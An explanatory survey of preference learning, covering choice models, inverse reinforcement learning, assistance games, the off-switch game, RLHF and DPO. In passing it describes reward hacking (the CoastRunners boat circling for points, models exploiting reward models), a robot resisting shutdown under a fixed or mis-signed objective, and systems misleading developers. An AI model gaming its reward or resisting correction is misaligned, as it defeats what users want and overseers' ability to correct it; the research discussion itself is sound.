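# Preference learning: how AI systems infer what a person wants from behaviour and feedback

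## The problem, and the model of human choice behind every method

In preference learning, an AI system tries to work out what a person wants from evidence, such as what the person does, which of two outputs they prefer, or what they say, instead of being given the whole objective in advance. Product recommendation has used preference learning for years, and chatbot companies use it to turn a model that merely continues text into one that answers in ways people like. The methods use different kinds of evidence, but they all rely on an assumption about how a person's wants lead to choices. Changing that assumption can reverse what a system concludes from the same behaviour.

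Preference learning is useful because a written objective can fail to capture what its designers want. OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, using reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical score). Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the course quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the trained agent settled in an isolated lagoon and circled there, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet scored on average 20% more than human players. The training had worked, but OpenAI had wrongly assumed that the score would stand in for finishing the race.

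Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, discuss the boat alongside a textbook case, a cleaning robot that maximises the dirt it picks up and so keeps spilling dirt to collect it again. They also quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who in 1960 imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner could go bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

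### Between obedience and judgment

ARCHES lists twenty-nine research directions that might help prevent AI from causing human extinction. One is preference learning, which Critch and Krueger define as ensuring that an AI system can learn to act as someone else, typically a person, would prefer. They place it under the simplest case, one person instructing one system, which sets aside the question of whose preferences count when people disagree.

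They compare the task to a chief executive asking an employee to help raise the company's profits. She hopes, without saying so, that the employee won't conspire to have her replaced by someone more effective or hack into a competitor's bank account. She could never list everything she hopes the employee won't do, so the employee has to infer it from the surroundings.

An AI system in the employee's place can err by following instructions too literally or by relying too much on its own judgment. Critch and Krueger borrow the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a superintelligent factory manager told to make as many paperclips as possible this year. Taken literally, the instruction permits filling a region of space two light-years across with paperclips. But a system that uses its own judgment and makes no paperclips will soon lose its place in the market to one that does. Preference learning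 has to balance literal obedience and independent judgment.

ARCHES presents preference learning mainly as a way to reduce the risk of unrecognised misalignment. In that scenario, developers build a system powerful enough to change the world irreversibly, overestimate how well its aims fit human interests, and deploy it. The system itself might contribute to that mistake by misleading them. ARCHES calls a system "misaligned" only if humanity could not survive its deployment.

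Critch and Krueger had two reservations about their own proposal. They reported a concern that the methods of 2020 might not capture preferences in enough detail to direct a very powerful system safely, in which case only work likely to scale would help prevent extinction. They also noted that a precise understanding of what people want is useful to anyone who means them harm. A system or an institution could satisfy someone's short-term wishes to win their trust, then exploit it. They therefore wanted developers to combine preference learning with methods that make the system use what it learns for the person's benefit.

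Critch soon grew more sceptical. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, a November 2020 post, he gave preference learning one point out of ten for helpfulness to existential safety and four for educational value. He expected companies to use it mostly to model consumers well enough to sell them products and advertisements, and he thought progress would bring powerful systems into use sooner, leaving less time for treaties. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the use of human comparisons in training, objected in the comments that preference learning has a direct benefit, because developers who can better control what their systems try to do are less likely to release competent systems that pursue things no one wants. Critch later replied that giving every user a loyal system does not automatically make society as a whole better able to survive. They disagreed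 about how much of the total risk comes from single systems with the wrong aims. Neither disputed that preference learning helps make a system do what its user wants.

### Reading wants out of behaviour

A reward function assigns a number to each situation or output, with higher numbers for those that are more wanted. A policy is the rule by which a person or an AI system picks what to do in each situation. In the boat race, the game's score was the reward function and circling in the lagoon was the policy. For a language model, the situation is the user's prompt and the action is the response. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that scores well on it. Preference learning must first infer the reward function from human behaviour.

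The behaviour these systems learn from comes in roughly three kinds. People can demonstrate a task, as in inverse reinforcement learning. They can work with the system towards a goal that only they fully know, which researchers model as an assistance game. Or they can compare and rate the system's outputs, which is how developers train most chatbots.

Neither behaviour nor feedback directly shows what a person wants. Critch and Krueger describe behaviour as the output of a mapping that takes in a person's preferences, so inferring the preferences means running the mapping backwards. But the mapping also depends on the person's beliefs, attention, memory and planning. In Critch and Krueger's example, a doctor prescribes penicillin to a patient with a known allergy. An intern who assumes that the doctor's beliefs are correct must conclude that she wants to harm the patient or that the allergy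 has gone. An intern who allows that the doctor may not know about the allergy asks her. The interns interpret the same action differently because they have different models of the doctor.

A choice model is an assumed link between what a person wants and what they do or say they prefer. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one choice model can cover most of the evidence researchers had used until then. They proposed treating every piece of behaviour as a choice from a set of options, and assuming that the person picks, approximately, the option with the highest reward. The modeller supplies the set of options, which the person may never have seen laid out. The modeller also translates each option into something a robot could do, because a reward function can score the robot's path but not a person's shove or sentence.

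For example, a person who switches a robot off could have left it alone instead. Leaving it alone corresponds to the path the robot was about to take, and switching it off corresponds to the path so far followed by standing still. The robot can therefore treat the button press as a comparison between these two paths and learn that carrying on would have been worse than stopping. The table gives some of the other cases that Jeon and colleagues work through.

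| What the person does | Options the model assumes | What the choice is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two paths | The two paths | The picked path has the higher reward |
| Demonstrates a task | Every path they could have shown | The path shown is at or near the top |
| Pushes the robot mid-movement | Every push they could have given | The path bent by this push beats those other pushes would have produced |
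| Gives an instruction | Every instruction they could have given | Paths that fit these words do better on average than paths that fit other words |
| Rewards or punishes | Reward, punishment | Whether the robot did better than the person expected |
| Writes a reward function | Every function they could have written | The function leads to good behaviour in the settings used for training |

The row on instructions concerns the balance between obedience and judgment. A robot told not to go into the water could comply literally by never moving. But someone who wanted it to stay still would have said so, and a robot that considers what the person could have said instead can infer that they meant something else. In the last row, even a written objective is only evidence about the real one, which leaves the system appropriately unsure how to behave in new settings. This would not have prevented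 the boat's failure, because it relies on designers choosing objectives that work in training, and the boat's score failed in the same game that OpenAI was training on.

Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that this generality has risks. When the options are implicit, the modeller may get them wrong. If the model of the human is wrong, a robot that adapts to people may learn a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

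### Noisily rational choice

"Approximately the best option" still needs numbers. The usual choice model is noisily rational choice, also called Boltzmann rationality. It makes the probability of picking an option proportional to an exponential of its reward:

P(picks a) = exp(λ × r(a)) / [sum of exp(λ × r(b)) over all options b]

Here r(a) is the reward of option a, and λ, the rationality parameter, measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Many papers write it as β, which also stands for a different quantity in language model training. Suppose three routes to work are worth 2, 1 and 0 to a commuter. With λ = 1, the commuter takes them about 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. With λ = 3, the commuter takes the best route about 95% of the time. At λ = 0 all three routes are equally likely, and as λ grows without limit, the probability of taking the best route approaches 100%.

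Jeon and colleagues derive this formula for a person who settles for results that are, on average, within some margin of the best. Of all the choice patterns that fit that description, it makes the fewest further assumptions. A wider margin means a lower λ. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) mentions another justification, in which a person must spend energy to find out which option is best, but holds that noise cannot account for all the ways people fall short of acting optimally. The model is odd even on its own terms because, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out, a person whose errors followed the formula exactly would have to know the exact value of every option.

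The noise in people's choices is also useful, because it shows how strongly they prefer one option to another. If a commuter always takes the best route, an observer learns nothing about how much worse the others are. If the commuter takes the second-best route fairly often and the third almost never, the observer can also estimate the gaps between them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves a version of this for people who are still learning what to do. If the observer assumes only that the learner's average loss from past mistakes shrinks towards zero, the observer can in general recover only the preferred action in each situation. If the learner is noisily rational, the observer can estimate the whole reward function, with an error that depends on how often the learner visits each situation.

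With just two options the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which has the same form as the Elo ratings of chess players:

P(prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ × [r(a) − r(b)]))

The probability of choosing the higher-scoring option depends only on the difference between the two scores. With λ = 1, it is 50% when the difference is zero, 73% when it is one, and 95% when it is three. Errors are therefore most common when the options are close in value, which *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) considers a strength of the model. Economists call the same equation the binary logit model of consumer choice (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). It is also the standard way to fit a reward model, the network that predicts which outputs people prefer.

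The model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score changes none of them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore advise interpreting a learned reward only through the comparisons and rankings it implies. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the model deliberately minimal and does not claim that human values really are single numbers.

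### Tea or coffee

An example shows how much λ matters. A person prefers one of two drinks, tea or coffee, by one unit of reward, and an observer initially has no idea which. The person picks tea.

With λ = 1, a tea-lover picks tea 73% of the time and a coffee-lover picks it 27% of the time. By Bayes' rule, an observer who starts with even odds and sees one choice of tea should put 73% on "prefers tea". Each further choice of tea multiplies the odds by exp(1), about 2.7. After three in a row, the odds are about 20 to 1, a probability of 95%.

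With λ = 3, one choice multiplies the odds by exp(3), again about 20. The observer now reaches 95% after one cup instead of three.

Papers normally keep λ at zero or above, but a negative λ can describe someone who tends to choose against their own interest. At λ = −1, the person picks the worse drink 73% of the time, so seeing them choose tea once should lower the probability of "prefers tea" to 27%. One observed choice can therefore support 73%, 95% or 27%, and the conclusion depends on the assumed λ as much as on the data.

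More data does not always help. A tea-lover with λ = 1 and a coffee-lover with λ = −1 order tea and coffee in the same proportions, so no number of orders can distinguish them. An observer who wrongly assumes λ = 1 for the coffee-lover will grow more certain, as the orders accumulate, that this person prefers tea.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that earlier work typically left λ out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or fixed it by rule of thumb. They showed that setting λ too high does more harm than setting it too low. The probability that the model assigns to a mistaken choice under the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed λ rises. If a coffee-lover takes tea by a slip, an observer with λ = 1 still gives a 27% probability that the person prefers coffee, while one with λ = 3 gives only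 5%. Setting λ too low mostly slows learning. At λ = 0.5, the observer needs six cups to reach 95%.

They addressed this by giving people a known reward function to aim for, measuring how well the people did, and fitting λ to the result. In a study with seven users steering through a grid world, the fitted value worked better than the default for demonstrations, which were hard to give because the controls were slippery. It did no worse than the default for comparisons, which the users found easy. Seven people is a very small sample, and the method requires telling people what to aim for, which is rarely possible outside a laboratory.

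A single fixed λ matters less in training language models than the tea example suggests, because the size of the preference is also unknown. Tripling λ and dividing every score by three leaves all predictions unchanged. But varying λ from one judgment to the next can make a large difference. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) built a training set whose recorded preferences favoured an answer with a known reasoning error three times as often as the correct one. Models trained with a fixed λ, at any of four values between 0.1 and 1, gave the correct answer on fewer than 2% of test samples. When the researchers lowered λ for each judgment that looked biased, the model answered 67.6% correctly, compared with 42.4% before this training.

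The preferences were simulated. The information about which ones to distrust came from outside the preferences, from a second language model that estimated how likely each was to reflect a bias, after a correction based on twenty labelled examples per type of bias. For the four types on which this model was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one percentage point.

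## Inferring wants from actions: inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from a record of what someone did and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Economists have long worked on the same problem under another name, and Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that their "dynamic discrete choice" model makes the same predictions about behaviour as the usual machine-learning model. A labour economist might use such a model to infer what workers value from the jobs they accept, and an engineer might use one to infer a reward function from the flights of expert helicopter pilots.

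### From demonstrations to a reward

An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) system needs a description of the environment: the states a person can be in, the actions they can take, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. It also needs demonstrations, a log of which action the person took in which state. The system proposes a candidate reward function, predicts how someone with that reward would behave under an assumed model of how people choose, and compares the prediction with the log. A candidate scores higher if it makes the logged actions more likely. The system outputs a reward function, which ordinary reinforcement learning can then use to train a policy.

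When people act over many steps, the choice model has to account for later rewards as well as immediate ones. The exponential formula for noisily rational choice still applies, but each action's long-run value replaces its reward. This value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor γ, which is between 0 and 1.

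The main versions of IRL differ in how they choose among candidate reward functions. If the system assumes perfect behaviour, too many candidates fit. For example, a reward function that gives every situation the same number makes every action optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell's algorithms of 2000 and Abbeel and Ng's of 2004 used a max-margin rule to choose, from the rewards that make the demonstrated behaviour optimal, one under which it beats the alternatives by a wide margin. Ramachandran and Amir introduced Bayesian IRL in 2007, which allows for noisy behaviour and keeps a probability for every candidate. Ziebart and colleagues introduced maximum-entropy IRL in 2008, which also allows for noise, but applies the exponential rule to whole paths and has no explicit prior over rewards.

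### What behaviour leaves open

Allowing for noise rules out many candidates, but not all. Suppose a person joins the queue at a café and then has a coffee, and let γ be 0.9. An observer might conclude that queueing is worth −1 to the person, coffee 10, and leaving the counter without coffee 0. Joining the queue is then worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. But the person might instead value queueing at 8, coffee at 0, and leaving without coffee at −10. Joining is then worth 8 + 0.9 × 0, which is also 8. In both cases, coffee is worth 10 more than leaving. A person with either set of values would make the same choices with the same frequencies, so watching for longer would not show the observer which set is right.

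Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved the general result. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward r for taking action a in state s to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ × [expected Φ of the next state]

A noisily rational person behaves the same way under r and r′, and every reward function that fits the behaviour has this form. Researchers call the added terms potential shaping. In the café, Φ is −10 at the counter and 0 everywhere else.

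The gap arises because the reward function has more unknowns than behaviour can determine. With n states and k actions, the reward function contains n × k numbers. The choice probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only n × (k − 1) independent facts, one too few for each state. Unlimited data does not help, and neither does knowing λ exactly. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, and adds that behaviour does not determine the reward in any situation the person never reaches.

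Whether this matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a system needing only to imitate someone does not need their true preferences. A robot that fetches coffee from the same café can use either reward function. But if the café closes, joining the queue leads straight back to the street without any coffee. Each time the robot queues, it then gets −1 under the coffee-lover's reward function and 8 under the queue-lover's, so a robot trained on the second would queue all day.

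Watching the same person outside the closed café would settle the question. Cao and colleagues show that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant, provided that the person's reward is the same in both. Economists often add an assumption instead. In a classic model of bus maintenance, which Kang describes, the modeller chooses in advance a payoff for replacing the engine, and this determines the rest of the reward. Kang also examines adversarial IRL, a neural-network method designed to learn the split between reward and shaping from data. It succeeds only if the reward depends on the state alone, actions have no random effects, the environment's states connect in suitable ways, and training reaches an exact optimum.

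All these remedies assume that the choice model is correct. Skalse and Abate argue that no simple model will fit people exactly. For example, most IRL algorithms assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, but behavioural research suggests that they discount hyperbolically, putting extra weight on the near term.

### Making the person a partner

Even a perfectly inferred reward function would not be enough to make a robot helpful. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) raised two objections to using IRL to build robots that assist people. The first is that a robot that watches someone in the morning may learn that they want coffee, but it shouldn't start wanting coffee itself. This is easily fixed by giving the robot the permanent aim of maximising the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. The second is that IRL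 assumes the person is doing the task efficiently, and working efficiently is a poor way to teach. Someone who quickly makes a cup of coffee never shows the robot where the spare beans are, or what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long.

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), now usually called an assistance game, a person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ that only the person observes, though both know the probability distribution θ is drawn from. Each sees the other's actions. The game gives no separate reward for teaching or learning, but both benefit when the robot learns θ.

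Games in which two players hold different information are generally extremely hard to solve. Here the only private information is θ, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could reduce the game to a planning problem for a single agent that cannot observe the full state (a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP). The robot needs to remember only the current state and its probabilities over θ, not the whole history. The reduced problem can still be very hard, and its solution assumes that the person and robot have agreed on their policies beforehand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program a person to follow such a policy.

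Their office-supplies example shows why a person might not take the action they like best. The person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. They make two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The robot initially treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Suppose that θ is 0.49, a very slight preference for staples, and that the robot assumes the person simply makes what they like best. If the person makes two staples, the robot infers only that θ is below 0.5. The average of those values is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. If the person had made one of each, the robot would have inferred that they were indifferent.

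| The person makes | Worth | The robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

The person gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1 from the robot. In the best joint solution, the person makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55), and the robot infers from that choice that θ is in this range.

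The effect also appeared in simulated navigation. A simulated person steered a robot around a grid, and the robot used maximum-entropy IRL to work out which areas were valuable. An efficient demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A teaching demonstration also visited other good areas. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, teaching did better on every measure. It worked best when the robot assumed a moderate λ. If λ was too low, the robot learned nothing from the path, and if it was too high, many different reward functions predicted the same path.

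### Reading a teacher, or someone who isn't teaching

If a person is teaching a robot, the robot should in principle interpret their actions as lessons. But the robot may not know whether the person is teaching. For example, someone who is allowed to walk on both grass and pavement might happen to take the pavement without thinking about the robot. A robot that interprets this as a lesson will conclude too confidently that grass is forbidden, because a teacher would have walked on the grass to show that it was allowed.

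Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that this mistake leads to results at least as bad as the opposite one, taking a teacher's actions literally. The proof starts with a literal robot and a person who isn't teaching. If the person adapts to that robot, the pair does at least as well as before. If instead the robot starts to assume the person is teaching, and the person doesn't change, the pair does no better and may do worse, because the literal robot was already the best match for that person.

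They then tested both robots on recorded demonstrations from sixty people, some of whom had been asked to teach. Each person moved through a grid with three colours of tile, and the robot had to infer which colours were safe. The literal robot was more accurate with people just doing the task, as the proof suggested. It was also slightly more accurate with people trying to teach, although that difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that the teaching model described only 70% of the would-be teachers better than the literal model did, but this accounted for only part of the shortfall. Milli and Dragan also showed that a model can predict people's actions better and still lead to worse inferences about what they want.

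Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend robots that expect people to teach them through their actions. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes out of blocks. At one point, the only good move towards shape A is to place a block at the side, while for shape B the side and the top are equally good. A literal robot, which doesn't expect teaching, doubles its odds on A when it sees a block go to the side. If it started with less than a one-third probability on A, it still ends up below 50% and completes B, however rational it takes the person to be. Someone who wants A has no move that would stop it. A robot that expects teaching reasons that a person who wanted B would have used the top, so it infers that the person wants A.

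Milli and Dragan's evidence comes from real demonstrations, while the block example is a constructed case in which the person does teach. The example still shows that a literal robot may be right more often and yet leave some people unable to correct it, a problem that average accuracy can hide.

### The off switch

The most drastic way to correct a robot is to switch it off. A robot with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent this. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it has been switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines what would happen if the robot were unsure of the objective.

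Let u be the value to the person of an action the robot is considering, with switching off worth 0. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is E[u]. If it instead announces the action and waits, a rational person who knows u will allow the action when u is positive and switch the robot off when u is negative, so the expected value is E[max(u, 0)]. This is at least as large as both E[u] and 0, so waiting is never worse than acting at once or than the robot switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to u being positive and some to its being negative.

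Suppose the robot gives a 75% chance to u = 4 and a 25% chance to u = −8. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 8 = 1. Waiting has an expected value of 0.75 × 4 = 3, because the person blocks the action if u = −8. The difference of 2 is the value of the person's information.

That incentive shrinks as the robot becomes more certain of u, and it also depends on the person's competence. If the person decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth only 0.5 in this example, so the robot would do better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that acting without waiting is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later worked out the robot's choice for any pattern of beliefs and human error. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling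 game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) again found that the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

Uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient, because the robot must be uncertain about the right things. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) describes a robot whose programmers have a 10% chance of getting a sign wrong, which would make it treat a loss of 50 as a large gain. The robot is unsure about θ, but it doesn't consider that its reward formula might contain an error. If the sign is wrong, it takes the harmful action whatever the person says and ignores the order to shut down. The disaster happens 5% of the time, for an expected loss of 2.5, which is more than the largest possible gain in the game. Carey notes that a wrong prior over what people want can cause the same failure. Hard-coding the robot to obey the shutdown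 order restores a positive expected value of 0.9, unless the robot can avoid situations in which anyone could give the order.

Carey's point weakens the off-switch argument where people would most need it, because an off switch is there in case the designers made a mistake, and the guarantee assumes they avoided certain mistakes. Critch and Krueger cite the result in ARCHES, which treats corrigibility, a system's cooperation with attempts to correct it, as a research direction separate from preference learning.

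The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its example, an assistant has code that will delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely.

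| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best reply is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which yields 1 on average. The pair averages 1.75 if the assistant runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code, because a mistake with the old code does little harm. So even a perfectly rational person is better off with an assistant that sometimes acts without asking.

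Garber and colleagues prove that in some games, giving the person more information makes the assistant defer less in the best joint solution, and that in others, giving the assistant less information has the same effect. The extra information never lowers the pair's expected payoff, so the reduced deference is not a failure by the person's own standards. But the assistant has the person's payoffs right in Garber's games and not in Carey's. Someone who sees an assistant skip the check cannot tell from that alone whether it has the payoffs right.

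### Assistance games in practice

For years researchers solved assistance games only in tiny worlds, typically with ten or fewer possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game with more than 10^400 possible goals in the block-building game Minecraft. A person sees the blueprint of a house and starts building, and the assistant has to infer the design from the person's actions. Each block correctly placed or removed adds 1 to the reward, and each mistake subtracts 1.

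A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed because most of the assistant's guesses were wrong early in training, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from planning. A neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next moves, and a search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero uses those predictions to plan. With a simulated person, the assistant built 27% of the house and cut the person's block actions from 200 to 158. The share of the house the pair completed rose from 71% to 80%.

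Real users also needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. Participants were impressed that the assistant removed the remaining wrong blocks after they had removed one or two. The study did not include an assistant trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind most chatbots, so it does not show that assistance games work better than that method.

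An assistant that communicates in words can also ask the user what they want. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply the logic of the off-switch game to deciding when to ask. Their system, REVOIR, uses a language model to list what an ambiguous request might mean and weight each possibility. It then simulates the user's answers to a possible question, estimates how much better its next action would be with each answer, and subtracts a penalty for bothering the user. It asks only if asking still comes out better than acting immediately.

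In a household planning benchmark, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. It also beat a system that always asked by about six percentage points. When users could easily correct the assistant afterwards, REVOIR often estimated that asking first would bring no benefit. Ordinary reasoning models did not adapt in this way, and asked less as their reasoning effort increased.

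Both assistants rely on a model of the user. In the REVOIR tests, a language model simulated the user, and the researchers gave the assistant a different model of the user to avoid making the task too easy. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of a Minecraft player, using recordings of five people. The model closest to noisily rational choice completed 79% of a house in three minutes, while real people completed 25%, and it predicted their individual moves very poorly. The researchers chose a model that combined imitation of the recordings with planning, which completed 26% in the same time.

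## Training on comparisons: RLHF and the methods that followed

Predicting what a person will do next is hard, as the Minecraft recordings showed. Asking the person which of two outputs is better avoids much of this difficulty. They don't need to be able to do the task, and the choice model only has to describe a single judgment between two options the person can see. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to many such judgments and then trains a policy to score well under that model.

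### From backflips to chatbots

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents without giving them the true score. People watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the one closer to the goal. The researchers fitted a neural network to these choices using the Bradley–Terry model and used its output as the reward. People kept comparing new clips as the agent improved.

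With 700 comparisons, the robots nearly matched ones trained on the true reward across eight tasks. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. The agent never got past the first level of Q*bert, possibly because people found its short clips confusing. The method was most useful for a task that had no written reward. The researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

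In 2022, OpenAI used the same approach to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that followed instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe the work in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. OpenAI first trained the model on written answers to about 13,000 prompts. For about 33,000 prompts, a team of about 40 contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and they also preferred a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters to GPT-3. Contractors who had supplied no training data had similar preferences, though contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons.

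### The three steps

RLHF for language models begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers to example prompts. Liu and colleagues point out that these answers are expensive to write and that there is rarely one correct answer for qualities like tone or harmlessness. Comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one, so developers use comparisons for the next step. They usually keep a copy of the fine-tuned model as the reference model.

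Liu and colleagues give an example from a public dataset in which someone asks two chatbots who the president of South Africa is. One answers "Jacob Zuma", who left office in 2018. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and warns that its information may be out of date. The person prefers the second answer, but the recorded choice doesn't show whether they cared about the name, the warning or both.

Collecting such choices at scale is slow and costly. Nathan Lambert writes in the online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a small contract with a data company costs about $500,000 and lasts six weeks, and that developers often have to throw out the early batches. The answers should come from the model in training or a closely related one, because models differ in how they write, so the data become less useful as the model changes. Lambert also notes that the preferred answer need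 not be correct, only better than the alternative.

The second step fits the reward model. Developers take a language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and response y. For each comparison, in which a person preferred response w to response l, the Bradley–Terry loss is

loss = −log P(prefers w to l) = log(1 + exp(−[r(x, w) − r(x, l)]))

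The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.31 if the preferred response scores higher by 1, and 1.31 if it scores lower by 1. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over all comparisons. The loss leaves out λ because scaling the scores has the same effect.

In the third step, the language model becomes the policy π, and training looks for the policy that maximises

[average of r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

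Here π_ref is the reference model and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over the trained model's responses. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as their behaviour diverges. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely while penalising divergence from the reference model. The classic algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which also limits how far each update can move the model. Liu and colleagues warn that without the penalty, the model may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving its answers.

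### How β turns preferences into behaviour

The best policy for this objective has an exact form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula resembles noisily rational choice, with 1/β in place of λ and the reference model's probabilities as the starting point.

Suppose there are two possible answers. The reference model gives them equally often, and the reward model scores them 1 and 0. The table compares three policies.

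| How often the model gives the better answer | Average score | Divergence | Total with β = 1 | Total with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 73% | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

The best policy gives the better answer 73% of the time with β = 1 and more than 99.99% of the time with β = 0.1.

The 73% matches the Bradley–Terry rate for a score difference of 1. With β = 1, the model therefore gives each answer about as often as people prefer it, but with β = 0.1 it almost never gives the less popular answer, which won more than a quarter of the comparisons. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) report in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that standard implementations set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At those values, even when only a modest majority prefers an answer, the trained model gives that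 answer almost always.

The result also depends on the reference model. If the reference model gives the better answer only 1% of the time, training with β = 1 raises that to just under 3%, and training with β = 0.1 raises it to 99.6%. If it never gives that answer, training with any β above zero won't make the answer appear.

### Removing the reward model

PPO is hard to run. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, describe it as unstable, sensitive to its settings and in need of several model copies at once. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train on the comparisons directly. The method, known as DPO, starts from the formula for the best policy and solves it for the reward:

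r(x, y) = β × log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β × log Z(x)

The last term is a problem, because Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could write. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels:

r(x, w) − r(x, l) = β × (log[π*(w | x) / π_ref(w | x)] − log[π*(l | x) / π_ref(l | x)])

DPO puts the right-hand side into the Bradley–Terry loss, replacing π* with the model being trained. The loss no longer refers to a separate reward model, so lowering it changes the language model directly. The reward is implicit in how far the model's probabilities have moved. In the example with β = 1, the better answer went from 50% to 73% and the worse one from 50% to 27%. The two log ratios are 0.38 and −0.62, which differ by exactly 1, the original gap in score.

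DPO can therefore train on a fixed file of comparisons, much as supervised fine-tuning does, without generating and scoring new responses during training. *OffSeeker* (2026) used DPO on about 21,000 pairs of completed attempts to train research agents, because online training is expensive for such agents.

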